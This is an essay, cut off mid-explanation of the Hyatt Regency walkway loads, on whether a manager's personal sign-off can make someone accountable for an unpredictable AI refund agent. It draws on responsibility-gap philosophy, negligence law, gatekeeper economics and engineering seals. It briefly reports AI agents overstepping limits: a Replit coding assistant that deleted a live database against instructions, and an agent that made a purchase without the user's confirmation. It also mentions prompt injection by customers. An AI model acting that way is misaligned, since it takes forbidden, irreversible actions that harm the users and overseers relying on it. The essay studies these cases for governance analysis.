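# Personal sign-off for AI agents whose behaviour the signer cannot foresee

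## What a personal sign-off is and why AI agents strain it

A personal sign-off is a named person's recorded approval for an organisation to use a system. Engineers give one when they seal a design, and chief executives give one when they certify a company's accounts. Some rules and companies now call for one before an AI agent starts work. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own actions, such as sending messages, changing files or moving money. The signer, who gives the approval and may face sanctions over it, therefore cannot know in advance what the agent will do.

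Suppose a manager runs customer service at an online retailer that has bought an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy and, if the claim seems valid, sends the money. The product is ordinary. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) described an agent that could look up orders and process refunds "without requiring human intervention", and PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported that AWS was still adding to the line a year later. One supplier trained the model in the retailer's agent, a contractor connected it to the payment system, and the manager wrote the returns policy. She has seen a demonstration and a summary of some tests. On Wednesday the compliance department sends her a form that reads "Approved for use from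 Monday", with her name typed under a blank line.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Suppose she signs, and in its third week the agent refunds four hundred orders that nobody returned. People will ask who is responsible, and they may mean different things by "responsible".

They may be asking who has to answer for it. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. *ATA* (2025), a paper on agents whose decisions come with a formal proof, borrows a shorter definition, the obligation to justify one's conduct to an authority. The manager is accountable if the finance director can ask what she checked before signing and hold back her bonus if the answer is poor. If her answer is good, she has still been accountable, even though nothing happens to her.

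Moral responsibility is about whether the signer deserves blame. On the usual view, that depends on what she knew or should have known and how much control she had. If nobody involved meets those conditions, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person is responsible in the ordinary sense. The agent cannot fill this gap because, as an opinion piece in the magazine Undark (2026) points out, it can produce reasons and simulate regret but cannot bear a sanction or repair the damage.

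Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it can exist without personal fault. It falls mostly on the company. Here the retailer only loses its own money, but if the agent had promised customers a refund policy that did not exist, the retailer might have had to honour it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for policies their chatbots invented. The manager is personally liable only if some rule extends liability to her.

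Liability and blame can each occur without the other. The company can owe money when nobody did anything wrong. The manager could also sign the form without reading it and then see the agent behave perfectly for a year. She would still have done something blameworthy, but no one would ever ask her about it. Reviewing signatures only after an accident will miss that case.

### Four things a signature can assert

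A manager who signs "Approved for use" gives permission without making a claim that could be true or false, so it is unclear what the manager has vouched for. An attestation is the statement of fact behind a signature. For an automated system, that statement can be about behaviour, process, controls or risk.

| Attestation | What the manager might write | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | "The agent will pay only claims that meet the returns policy." | One payment outside the policy |
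| Process | "The team ran the 500 agreed test conversations and the legal department reviewed the failures." | A test or review that someone skipped |
| Controls | "The payment system blocks any refund above £200." | A refund of £201 that goes through |
| Risk | "I have seen the estimate of wrong payments, and I accept that loss for the company." | She never saw the estimate, or had no authority to accept the loss |

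(Some technical writers use the word more narrowly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps "attestation" for claims that another party can rely on without taking the issuer's word. A manager's attestation often rests on exactly her word.)

Most people probably take a signature to be a promise about the agent's behaviour, which is the hardest thing for the signer to promise because it concerns the future. One option is to narrow the promise. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose lead author once ran the US regulator of national banks, proposes that an accountable owner sign a claim about one installation of an agent. The claim is that the agent functions reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. The owner claims nothing outside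 those bounds. Each part of the claim is meant to be testable, so that it can be shown to be false. For example, the part about actions fails if the agent's permissions allow a kind of action that is not on the list. The owner is still attesting to behaviour, and much depends on how many errors "reliably" allows.

A process attestation is much safer to sign, because it can be true even if the agent turns out badly. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) includes such sign-offs throughout a system's life, with one on the statement of its purpose and others by developers as they change the model. Their value depends on whether the process would have caught the problem, and some processes check very little. At the lowest of the three levels of assurance that Hsu and colleagues describe, nobody runs the agent, and the institution may claim only "This is what we believe we have deployed".

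A manager who signs off on controls vouches for the things around the agent: its permissions, spending cap, logs and off switch. Many of these are ordinary software, so someone can test them on the day she signs, for example by attempting a £201 refund if the cap is £200. It is also easy to describe them wrongly on paper. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that allows an agent only to read data while its login also lets it write. Even a control that works exactly as she says may be the wrong one to use.

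Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place. Accepting it is more a decision than a description, but it implies that the signer knew of the risk and had the authority to accept it. It also matters whose risk it is. She can perhaps accept a loss of the retailer's money, but a customer whose valid claim the agent rejects has not accepted anything. The scheme of Hsu and colleagues records risk acceptances separately from test results and labels every entry by its origin: a measurement, the system's settings, a signed document, the owner's word, or nothing.

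### Why an agent's behaviour is hard to foresee

The retailer's old refund software issued a refund if the warehouse had scanned the parcel and the order was under thirty days old. Anyone could read that rule and predict what would happen in a given case. The agent gets an instruction such as "resolve the customer's problem within the returns policy" and works out the steps itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes such requests as coarse-grained, meaning that whoever receives one may have to break it down into smaller tasks. So the manager approves a goal without seeing a plan, because the agent doesn't make one until a customer writes in.

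A single refund may take an agent twenty steps, each depending on what the last one returned. If each step has a 99% chance of going right, and errors are independent, the whole chain goes right about 82% of the time. This estimate is rough because agents can notice and repair their own mistakes, but it shows that an agent that looks dependable at each step can be much less dependable over a whole task.

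An agent's result on the same case can also vary from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of a set of tasks. Where the model allowed it, they switched off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. Some variation should remain even then, from rounding in the arithmetic and from the load on the servers. They scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. Four successes out of five give 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and the smaller ones were often at least as consistent as the larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of going about a task.

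*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) has similar results. Over 50 tasks repeated under identical conditions, scores varied on 18% of tasks for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady. In a wider set of 87 tasks, one model passed 24 at least once, but only 12 of those on every run. These were hard tasks that the model mostly failed, so I would not apply the percentages to refunds, but one good demonstration is weak evidence of reliability there too.

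*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, examines randomness, ambiguous instructions and plans that change from run to run as possible causes of such variation. The manager can at least clarify ambiguous instructions, since she wrote the returns policy.

She can't control what customers write, and no set of test conversations can cover all of it. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models still do worse when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Customers can also deliberately include text that the agent may mistake for an instruction from the company, which is called prompt injection.

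An agent's access to tools also strains a personal sign-off. A chatbot's error is a bad sentence, which a person may or may not act on, but an agent with access to the payment system can make a wrong payment itself. The effects of that payment depend on other systems that the signer may never have seen. The incidents Rabanser and colleagues list include a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation.

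Finally, the system she signed for may change. If the supplier updates the model or the contractor gives the agent another tool, the installation may no longer stay within its bounds, even though nobody at the retailer decided anything. Hsu and colleagues therefore list in advance the changes that void the signed claim, including a new model that could alter tested behaviour and a new kind of action with more serious consequences. Without such a list, her signature stays on file after the system she approved has been replaced.

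### Unknown actions and unknown harms

The manager can know fairly well what kind of harm the agent might do, and how large it could be, without knowing exactly what the agent will do. She cannot say which customer will get a wrong refund next Thursday, or what steps will lead to it, but she may know that no single payment can exceed £200 because the payment system blocks anything larger.

Tomašev and colleagues list separate properties for a delegated task, including how uncertain the outcome is, how severe a failure would be and whether anyone can undo the effects. Rabanser and colleagues also separate likelihood from severity. Their safety score is one minus the product of the chance that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. They leave this score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time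 would look fine in that average.

Much of what the manager can know about harm therefore comes from the agent's permissions and doesn't require understanding how the model works. Hsu and colleagues sort actions largely by how reversible they are. Drafting an email for a person to send is fully reversible, unlike moving funds. Judging by actions alone, they rank an unsupervised agent that can only read data as less risky than an assistant that prepares a bank transfer for one-click approval.

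Limits of this sort do not prevent every harm, though. A cap of £200 per refund does not cap the total, and 5,000 wrong refunds of £200 in a night come to £1 million, so she also needs a limit on the rate. Payment limits also cannot stop the agent from revealing one customer's address to another, or from turning down valid claims more often when the customer writes poor English. She could foresee harms of that kind if she thought about them, but she could not use a cap to predict how large they will be.

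### Approving a deployment and approving an action

A company can require a person's approval at two points. In action approval, someone reviews each action, such as a refund, before it goes through. In deployment approval, someone decides once that the agent may start, and it then acts without asking. The autonomy scale of Hsu and colleagues accommodates both. At one level, a person approves every material action and sees what it will affect. At the highest level, the agent acts without approval at the time, within limits that software enforces.

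The person who approves an action can check specific details, such as the customer, the amount and the reason. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) argues for putting the safeguard there, and would require independent evidence that the preconditions for a consequential action hold, whatever the agent's reasoning was. Singapore's guidance on agents, as summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), also recommends checkpoints at which a human must approve. This is difficult partly because there are so many actions to approve. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) describe how hard it is to keep human oversight of every agent and every decision, and the refund agent was meant to spare people from reading each claim. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the difficulty. Where the logs show people approving by reflex,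 Hsu and colleagues treat the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

Deployment approval, the subject here, can include some action approval. For example, the manager may require a colleague to look at every refund above £100 as a condition of approval, which gives her a control she can attest to. She has decided everything below £100 in advance. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls an agent "a one-time instruction that keeps running" and compares it with a power of attorney, which is written down, names who receives control, limits what they may do, and can be revoked. According to the paper, people who hand control to agents today have none of these four safeguards. That seems too strong for a company that has a form and a spending cap, but the paper's remedy is sensible: a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry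 date after which the agent stops unless someone renews it.

The worry about all such schemes is that the signer becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. Elish (2019) uses the term in *Moral Crumple Zones*. It comes from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human.

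The manager was not at the controls when the four hundred refunds went out, as an operator would have been, but she could have refused to sign on Wednesday, or at least the form implied that she could. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for every agent to have a human owner who is accountable "in substance, not merely form". Can a signature like hers create that kind of accountability, or does it only supply someone to blame? And what could she truthfully have signed, given how little she knew?

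## Arguments about responsibility for behaviour no one could foresee

Someone can meet the two usual conditions for blame, control and knowledge, long before the harm occurs. A driver whose brakes fail without warning meets neither condition when she hits a cyclist. If a warning light had been on for a month, she meets both, because she knew about the warning and could have gone to a garage, even though she still couldn't stop the car at the moment of the crash. Much of the argument about sign-off is over whether the manager who approved the refund agent is like the driver with the warning light.

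### How learning machines open a gap

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for the result if she uses it as the manual describes. If the machine does something the manual doesn't mention, such as exploding or rolling on after she applies the brakes, she is not responsible because she had no control over it. People then turn to the manufacturer. But a learning machine can change its own rules while it runs, so no manufacturer could write such a manual. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. He did not think giving up these machines was realistic, so society is left with a gap in responsibility.

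One difference between the refund agent and these machines is that the model in a deployed agent normally stays fixed, as Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) point out in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*. It learned during training, and a conversation with a customer doesn't change it, although the agent may keep notes and the supplier may retrain the model. But there is still no manual for the agent's behaviour, because nobody wrote the rules that training produced, and its steps depend on messages that customers have yet to write.

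Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should answer for a war crime by an autonomous weapon, such as a robot that kills soldiers who are plainly surrendering. The programmers built it to decide for itself, so its decision was not theirs. The officer who sent it out didn't control the decision either. Sparrow thinks punishing the robot would make no sense because it cannot suffer. An army could still insist that the officer answer for the crime, but Sparrow objects that officers would then sometimes answer for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

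Sparrow's argument fits few real systems. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) stresses that Sparrow means a robot that can choose its own ends and reject its programmed rules. A robot with fixed limits on its conduct falls outside that class. The refund agent works towards a goal the manager gave it, under a cap it cannot lift, so Sparrow's argument hardly applies to the manager. Matthias's argument does apply, because it requires only that nobody can predict or control the machine well enough.

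Some writers deny that machines create the accountability gap. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter on military AI, attributes any such gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, take the same view of government offices. They use "ethics sink" for a gap that people hide by treating the machine as the responsible party. Some AI statutes now bar that defence. Schmitz and Bryson also argue that officials can check whether a system's output is correct without understanding how the model works. That seems right for an office that reads each output before acting on it. But the manager has given up such checks for refunds below £100, because the company bought the agent to avoid them.

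### Answering for the decision to release

The usual reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that someone who releases a system knowing that she can't predict it is responsible for that choice. The manager had no control in the third week, when the agent sent out four hundred wrong refunds, but she had some when the form arrived. Knowing that a system is unpredictable is also relevant knowledge, so unpredictability alone does not excuse someone who knew about it. It is less clear how much of the later harm she is responsible for.

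Courts have long dealt with this problem under the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In general it covers only harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, though British courts require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not its details. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though nobody would have predicted an explosion. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew spilled oil into Sydney harbour, and molten metal from welding work set it alight. The Privy Council held that the ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire because, on the evidence, they could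 not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water.

By this test the manager could foresee wrong refunds, even though she could not have said which ones or how many. But suppose the agent, trying to resolve a complaint, emails a customer's employer to check her story. Whether the manager could have foreseen this harm depends on how broadly one describes it. She could have foreseen that the agent would send a message it should not send, but probably not that it would contact a customer's employer. There is no formula for choosing between these descriptions, but the agent's permissions are perhaps the best guide. If she let it write to anyone outside the company, it seems fair to say that she took responsibility for the harm such messages can do. She did not take responsibility for harm from a security flaw that the supplier hid from her.

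Judges may also decide that a failure was more foreseeable than it was. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, warns that when even the developers cannot work out why a model failed, a court has little to go on except the outcome, and may infer from the accident that someone must have skipped a precaution. What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. Htin expects that once a public database has recorded a type of failure often enough, ignorance of it will no longer be a defence.

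The reply is weakest where the signer did nothing wrong. If the manager ran every sensible check, the expected losses were small and customers gained from faster refunds, then releasing the agent was reasonable, and there may be nobody to blame if it turns out badly. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, leaves room for this by asking who, "if anyone", is morally responsible. A related problem, which philosophers discuss as moral luck, arises when two managers sign after identical checks and only one of their agents misbehaves. Many people would blame the unlucky manager more. She has more to explain, and her company has more to repay, but it is hard to see how she could have become more culpable after signing without doing anything further.

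In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give two conditions for the control a person needs in order to be responsible for a system that acts by itself. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The refund agent fails this condition if it pays because a customer told a sad story that has no bearing on the returns policy. The second, tracing, requires that the system's conduct can be traced back to at least one person who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to predict each action. A sign-off form helps with half of the second condition, because a manager who signs knows that people will hold her responsible, but signing doesn't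 teach her what the agent can do.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argued that there are four responsibility gaps. The first is a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame. The next two are gaps in accountability, where people cannot explain to those affected what happened, or officials cannot explain it to the public. The fourth is a gap in active responsibility, where nobody regards preventing harm as their job. A signature could plausibly narrow the last three, because the signer knows in advance that she will have to explain the system and has time to prepare, but it would not make her culpable if she wasn't already.

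### Responsibility accepted in advance

Champagne and Tonkens think that consent can close the rest of the responsibility gap. They propose that a president or general should, as a condition of holding office, accept blame and punishment for whatever an army's autonomous robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility because a known person accepts it without knowing how much she will have to answer for. Her agreement makes her responsible even if she has no other causal link to the robot's act. They compare her to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job. They admit that this resembles scapegoating, but argue that informed and voluntary consent makes it fair. They also think she should get the praise when the robots do well.

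Champagne and Tonkens's proposal is probably the closest thing in philosophy to a defence of personal sign-off, though they do not endorse autonomous weapons. They expect sign-off to have two practical benefits. Someone who will be punished if the robots misbehave has reason to prevent it. A refusal to sign is also useful information, because nobody should deploy a system that nobody will accept responsibility for.

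One objection is that consent can transfer a penalty without transferring guilt. If a woman agrees to pay her brother's speeding fines, the court gets its money, but she hasn't driven too fast. Champagne and Tonkens foresee this kind of objection and reply that we can drop the assumption that responsibility requires a causal link between a person and an act. They may be right about accountability, and about punishment if the terms are clear. Their reply is much less plausible for blame, which is a judgement about what somebody did.

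The comparison with the captain is also doubtful. She trains her officers, can discipline them and knows their characters, so she has some idea of how they will act in a situation none of them has faced. Lasser-Chere and colleagues accept that software's record is good evidence of how it will perform under familiar conditions. They think it is a mistake to treat the record as evidence of character, which would let someone predict how the software will act in unfamiliar conditions. A manager with a year of clean refund logs therefore knows less about her agent than a captain knows about an officer she has served with for a year.

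Responsibility also depends on whether the signer consented freely. Champagne and Tonkens have in mind a head of state who can stop a deployment. The manager got a form on Wednesday for a launch on Monday, and may have thought she would lose her job if she refused. Champagne and Tonkens say that if someone forces a person to accept the contract, responsibility arguably falls on whoever applied the force. That rule is fair, but a signed form doesn't show whether the signer was pressured, so an investigator would have to look for evidence elsewhere.

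The danger with senior signers may be that no one ever holds them responsible. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake and punished no one. An institution that judges its own senior people has reasons to be lenient, but it may have fewer reasons to be lenient when the signer is a customer-service manager.

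Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* answers Sparrow by dividing responsibility for a robot along the military chain of command. A retailer could similarly make the supplier answer for the model, the contractor for the connection to the payment system and the manager for the returns policy. This matches responsibility to control more closely than having one person accept all of it in advance. But the agent may still fail because of how the parts fit together, even if everyone did an adequate job. Companies may like a single signature partly because it avoids an argument over who is responsible in such cases.

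### Punishment without discretion

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from accidents in which the people at the controls did make mistakes. On 28 March 1979, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Someone had left other valves shut after a test two days earlier, and these blocked a backup supply. The control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

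Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission found problems throughout the system but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made errors, but she adds that managers had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting the reactor down, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners to save money.

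In her second case, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two junior pilots to fly the plane. They had spent most of their flying hours monitoring systems of this type. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, with its wings meeting the air too steeply to hold it up. The two control sticks were not linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

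American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and replacements had begun on other aircraft. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. By the official standard, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. If the autopilot hands over as specified and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

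On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the crash, called them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, and Airbus has announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation (*AF447 Flight*, 2026), so the case is not over. The ruling supports Elish's view that the first accounts put too much blame on the pilots. It also means that people who serve as a crumple zone need not carry the blame permanently, though in this case the conviction took seventeen years.

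Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its operators could not tell that it had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish writes about public, mostly American, perceptions of blame and doesn't examine legal theories of liability, though she notes that courts have consistently treated the pilot as the person ultimately liable for a flight. The two cases she chose cannot show how often crumple zones form.

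A signer is in a better position than those operators in some ways. She has days to think, with no alarms going off, and she can refuse to sign. But executives and reporters can find her name on the form the morning after an accident, before anyone has examined the software.

Whether the manager could really say no matters a great deal. Schmitz and Bryson write that people who carry responsibility need both room to decide and an aversion to punishment, and that people in moral crumple zones have only the aversion. They describe a traditional bargain in public service, in which officials give up much of their discretion in return for little blame when their decisions follow the rules. A company breaks that bargain if it fixes the launch date, the supplier and the budget and then asks a manager to sign for the result. Tomašev and colleagues likewise treat delegation as transferring authority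 along with responsibility. If the retailer's manager could not have postponed Monday's launch, lowered the cap or ordered another test without someone's permission, she had the responsibility without the authority.

### What a penalty gives the signer reason to do

A rule that is unfair to signers might still prevent harm if the threat of a penalty makes them careful. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) is the standard analysis of rules like this. A gatekeeper is someone who can stop another person's misconduct by withholding cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to certify false accounts. Kraakman argues that penalties for gatekeepers make sense only if the gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at reasonable cost and the wrongdoer can't simply find another gatekeeper.

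A numerical example shows why the first condition matters. Suppose a signer must pay $500,000 if an agent causes serious harm, the chance of such harm is 2%, and a proper check would cost her $3,000. Without the check, her expected penalty is 2% of $500,000, or $10,000.

| | The check works well | The check hardly works |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm after checking | 1% | 1.9% |
| Expected penalty after checking | $5,000 | $9,500 |
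| Saving from the check | $5,000 | $500 |
| Her expected cost if she checks | $8,000 | $12,500 |
| Her expected cost if she does not | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If the check works well, she spends $3,000 to save $5,000, and the threat of a penalty has done some good. If it hardly works, she would spend $3,000 to save only $500, so she doesn't check and still faces an expected penalty of $10,000. The penalty then harms her without making anyone safer. Champagne and Tonkens assume that an accountable commander would work hard to make her robots behave, but this holds only if hard work makes enough difference.

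Larger penalties don't help much. To make the weak check worth $3,000, the penalty would have to rise to $3 million, and her expected cost would then be $60,000 whether she checked or not. Few people could pay that penalty. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) points out that someone who cannot pay a penalty in full has no reason to care about the part she cannot pay. Even the good check would save a signer with only $200,000 to lose just $2,000, so she would skip that too. Prison or a professional ban would still deter her, since neither depends on her savings.

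These sums assume that she pays whenever harm occurs. Under a negligence rule she would pay only if she had failed to take reasonable care. Htin explains reasonable care with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, by which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the harm's probability multiplied by its size. For a partial precaution, the relevant probability is the amount by which it lowers the risk. If the harm is also worth $500,000, a careful court would find the good check necessary and the weak one unnecessary. Htin worries that courts can't apply this formula to opaque systems, because nobody knows what adequate oversight of one would involve. If a court therefore accepts any customary check as reasonable care, the signer will spend $3,000 on one to escape an expected penalty of $10,000, even if it leaves the agent almost as dangerous as before.

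Penalties also affect who agrees to sign. Where the check hardly works, someone who estimates the risk correctly would want at least $10,000 in extra pay, and more if she dislikes gambling. Without that pay, careful people refuse first, and the signer is likely to be someone who thinks the agent is safer than it is, has little to lose, or isn't in a position to refuse. The signer may also be someone the company has promised to reimburse, which largely defeats the purpose of a personal penalty. Champagne and Tonkens hoped that no one would sign for dangerous systems, but a company needs only one signer. If the manager declines, the compliance department can send the form to her deputy, which is Kraakman's problem of the second gatekeeper. A company that wanted to learn from refusals would have to record them and show them to the next person it asked.

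The same pressures can keep a good system from being approved. Signers take the blame for harm that follows approval but hardly any for harm that follows delay. Henry Miller led the US Food and Drug Administration's review of the first genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. He was ready to recommend approval after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. According to Miller, a supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but would not sign because of how the speed would look if anything went wrong. Miller waited until the supervisor went on holiday and persuaded the supervisor's boss to sign. That was good for people with diabetes, but someone with worse data could have got round a refusal the same way.

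### The signer's liability and the company's

If the company pays the $500,000 instead, the penalty falls on a party that can change the system, whereas the manager can buy only the checks within her reach. Suppose the contractor would charge $4,000 to add an hourly limit on refunds, and that this would cut the chance of serious harm from 2% to 0.5%. The company has reason to buy the limit because it would save $7,500 in expected penalties. The manager has no budget and would have to ask for it. Companies can also usually pay larger sums than their employees can, and they can insure themselves. Htin expects insurers to do some of a regulator's work, since a firm will adopt a safety measure that costs less than it saves in premiums.

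Sometimes the party best placed to prevent the harm is outside the company. Htin applies Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should rest with whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. A developer can do the work of making a model easier to oversee once, during training, for much less than it would cost every customer to compensate for an opaque one. This is a reason not to place all the responsibility on the retailer, and a stronger reason not to place it all on one of its managers.

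Company liability also has weaknesses. Each company's maximum fine for Flight 447 came to less than €1,000 per person killed, too little to change how an aircraft maker or an airline behaves. Even a large fine falls on shareholders, and the executive who pushed for a quick launch may have collected a bonus and left by then. A company can also run out of money, so Shavell's problem applies to small firms as well as individuals. A personal penalty falls on someone who made a decision, and it can take forms, such as a ban, that don't work the same way on a company.

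The effect of a personal penalty therefore depends on what it is for. If the manager is penalised whenever the agent does harm, most of her risk is outside her control, as the example showed. If the company pays for the harm and she is penalised only for a false attestation, she can bring her risk close to zero by checking whether the statement is true and refusing to sign if it isn't. This penalty can work even when nobody can predict the agent's behaviour. It makes customers safer only if the statement is about something that affects them, such as whether a cap actually blocks payments, and if she has the time and access to check it.

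## What an engineer's seal certifies

Professional engineers in the United States already face this kind of penalty. When an engineer finishes the drawings for a bridge or a hotel, she signs and dates them and adds her seal, a stamp with her name, her licence number and the state that licensed her. She can lose her licence if she had no right to seal them, even if the structure is sound.

### Licences and responsible charge

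Each state has its own licensing board and statute. The boards' national council, NCEES, offers legislatures a template, the *Model Law* (2023). Under this template, an applicant normally needs an engineering degree, four years of progressive experience, passing scores on two national exams and five references. Once licensed, she may seal only work in her areas of competence.

Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), which fill in the details of the law, the seal certifies only that the engineer did the work herself or was in responsible charge of it. Responsible charge means direct control and personal supervision of the work. The rules recognise it only if the engineer meets and documents four conditions: the client came to her or her firm; she supervised the preparation of the documents and contributed before they were complete; she reviewed the final version; and she had the authority to make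 any necessary changes, and made them.

So the seal mainly certifies the process behind a design, and doesn't promise that the building will stand whatever happens to it. The engineer also vouches for the design itself to some extent, because the same rules forbid her to seal a plan that falls short of accepted engineering standards or endangers the public. States can add to this. In the Missouri Revised Statutes, *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005) made engineers personally responsible for the contents of whatever they sealed.

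Sealing a stranger's finished drawings is called "plan stamping", and the boards prohibit it even if the engineer reads every sheet and the drawings are good. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers, rules out review after the fact by someone who took no part in the design. This is probably because a reviewer sees only what is on the sheet, while a supervisor also knows which loads the designers considered and what they left out. An engineer can take over a colleague's unfinished job, but NCEES's rules then require her to redo all the professional work, including the calculations. She may reuse only things like the drafting.

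Anyone can complain to a board, which can reprimand, fine, suspend or strike off an engineer after a hearing. The grounds include negligence, false certification and sealing work she did not supervise. Discipline in one state can be grounds for discipline in another. The engineer and her employer are both responsible, and neither's responsibility removes the other's. Boards do pursue false claims of supervision. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *A.G. Opinion 2026-14A* (2026) describes a case in which the state board found that a firm without a current licence had misled clients and permit offices into thinking that its plans came from an engineer in lawful responsible charge. An engineer who had left the firm in 2023 said the plans were not his work.

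### What makes the seal reasonable to sign

An engineer can seal a design that nobody has built before, because so little about it is new. Steel of a given grade has a known strength, which the mill has tested. A building code sets how heavy a crowd the floor must hold and how much stronger than that it must be. Suppose she expects a connection to carry at most 10 tonnes in use, and the code requires it to hold 17 tonnes before it breaks. The ratio, 1.7, is a safety factor that covers bad welds, rough estimates and unusually large crowds. Others usually look at her drawings too, such as the city's plan reviewers and the company that makes the steel parts.

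She can also refuse to seal the work, and her refusal has some force because other people need the seal. For example, the Model Law forbids public officials to record a land survey without a surveyor's seal, and requires a professional engineer in responsible charge of public engineering works. If someone overrules her judgement and the public is in danger, she must notify her employer or client and any appropriate authority. NCDOT's *Ethics Program* (2026), a course for engineers in North Carolina, extends the warning to contractors and other affected parties.

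### The Hyatt Regency collapse

On 17 July 1981, between 1,500 and 2,000 people were in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City during a tea dance. Two walkways hung from the roof above them, one at the fourth floor and the other directly below it at the second. Both fell, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

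In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both walkways, and each walkway's steel beams rested on their own nuts on the rods. The fabricator, Havens Steel, had trouble making this arrangement and proposed two sets of rods instead, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and the other to hang the lower walkway from the upper one. The engineers agreed in early 1979.

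Each walkway put a load *P* on each of its connections. With continuous rods, a fourth-floor connection held only *P*, because the lower walkway's weight passed up the rod without loading the upper beam. After the change, the lower walkway pulled on that beam too, so the same connection held 2*P*. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the rope carries the same weight but the upper person's hands carry twice as much. The change may have looked harmless because the total load on the upper rods stayed the same.

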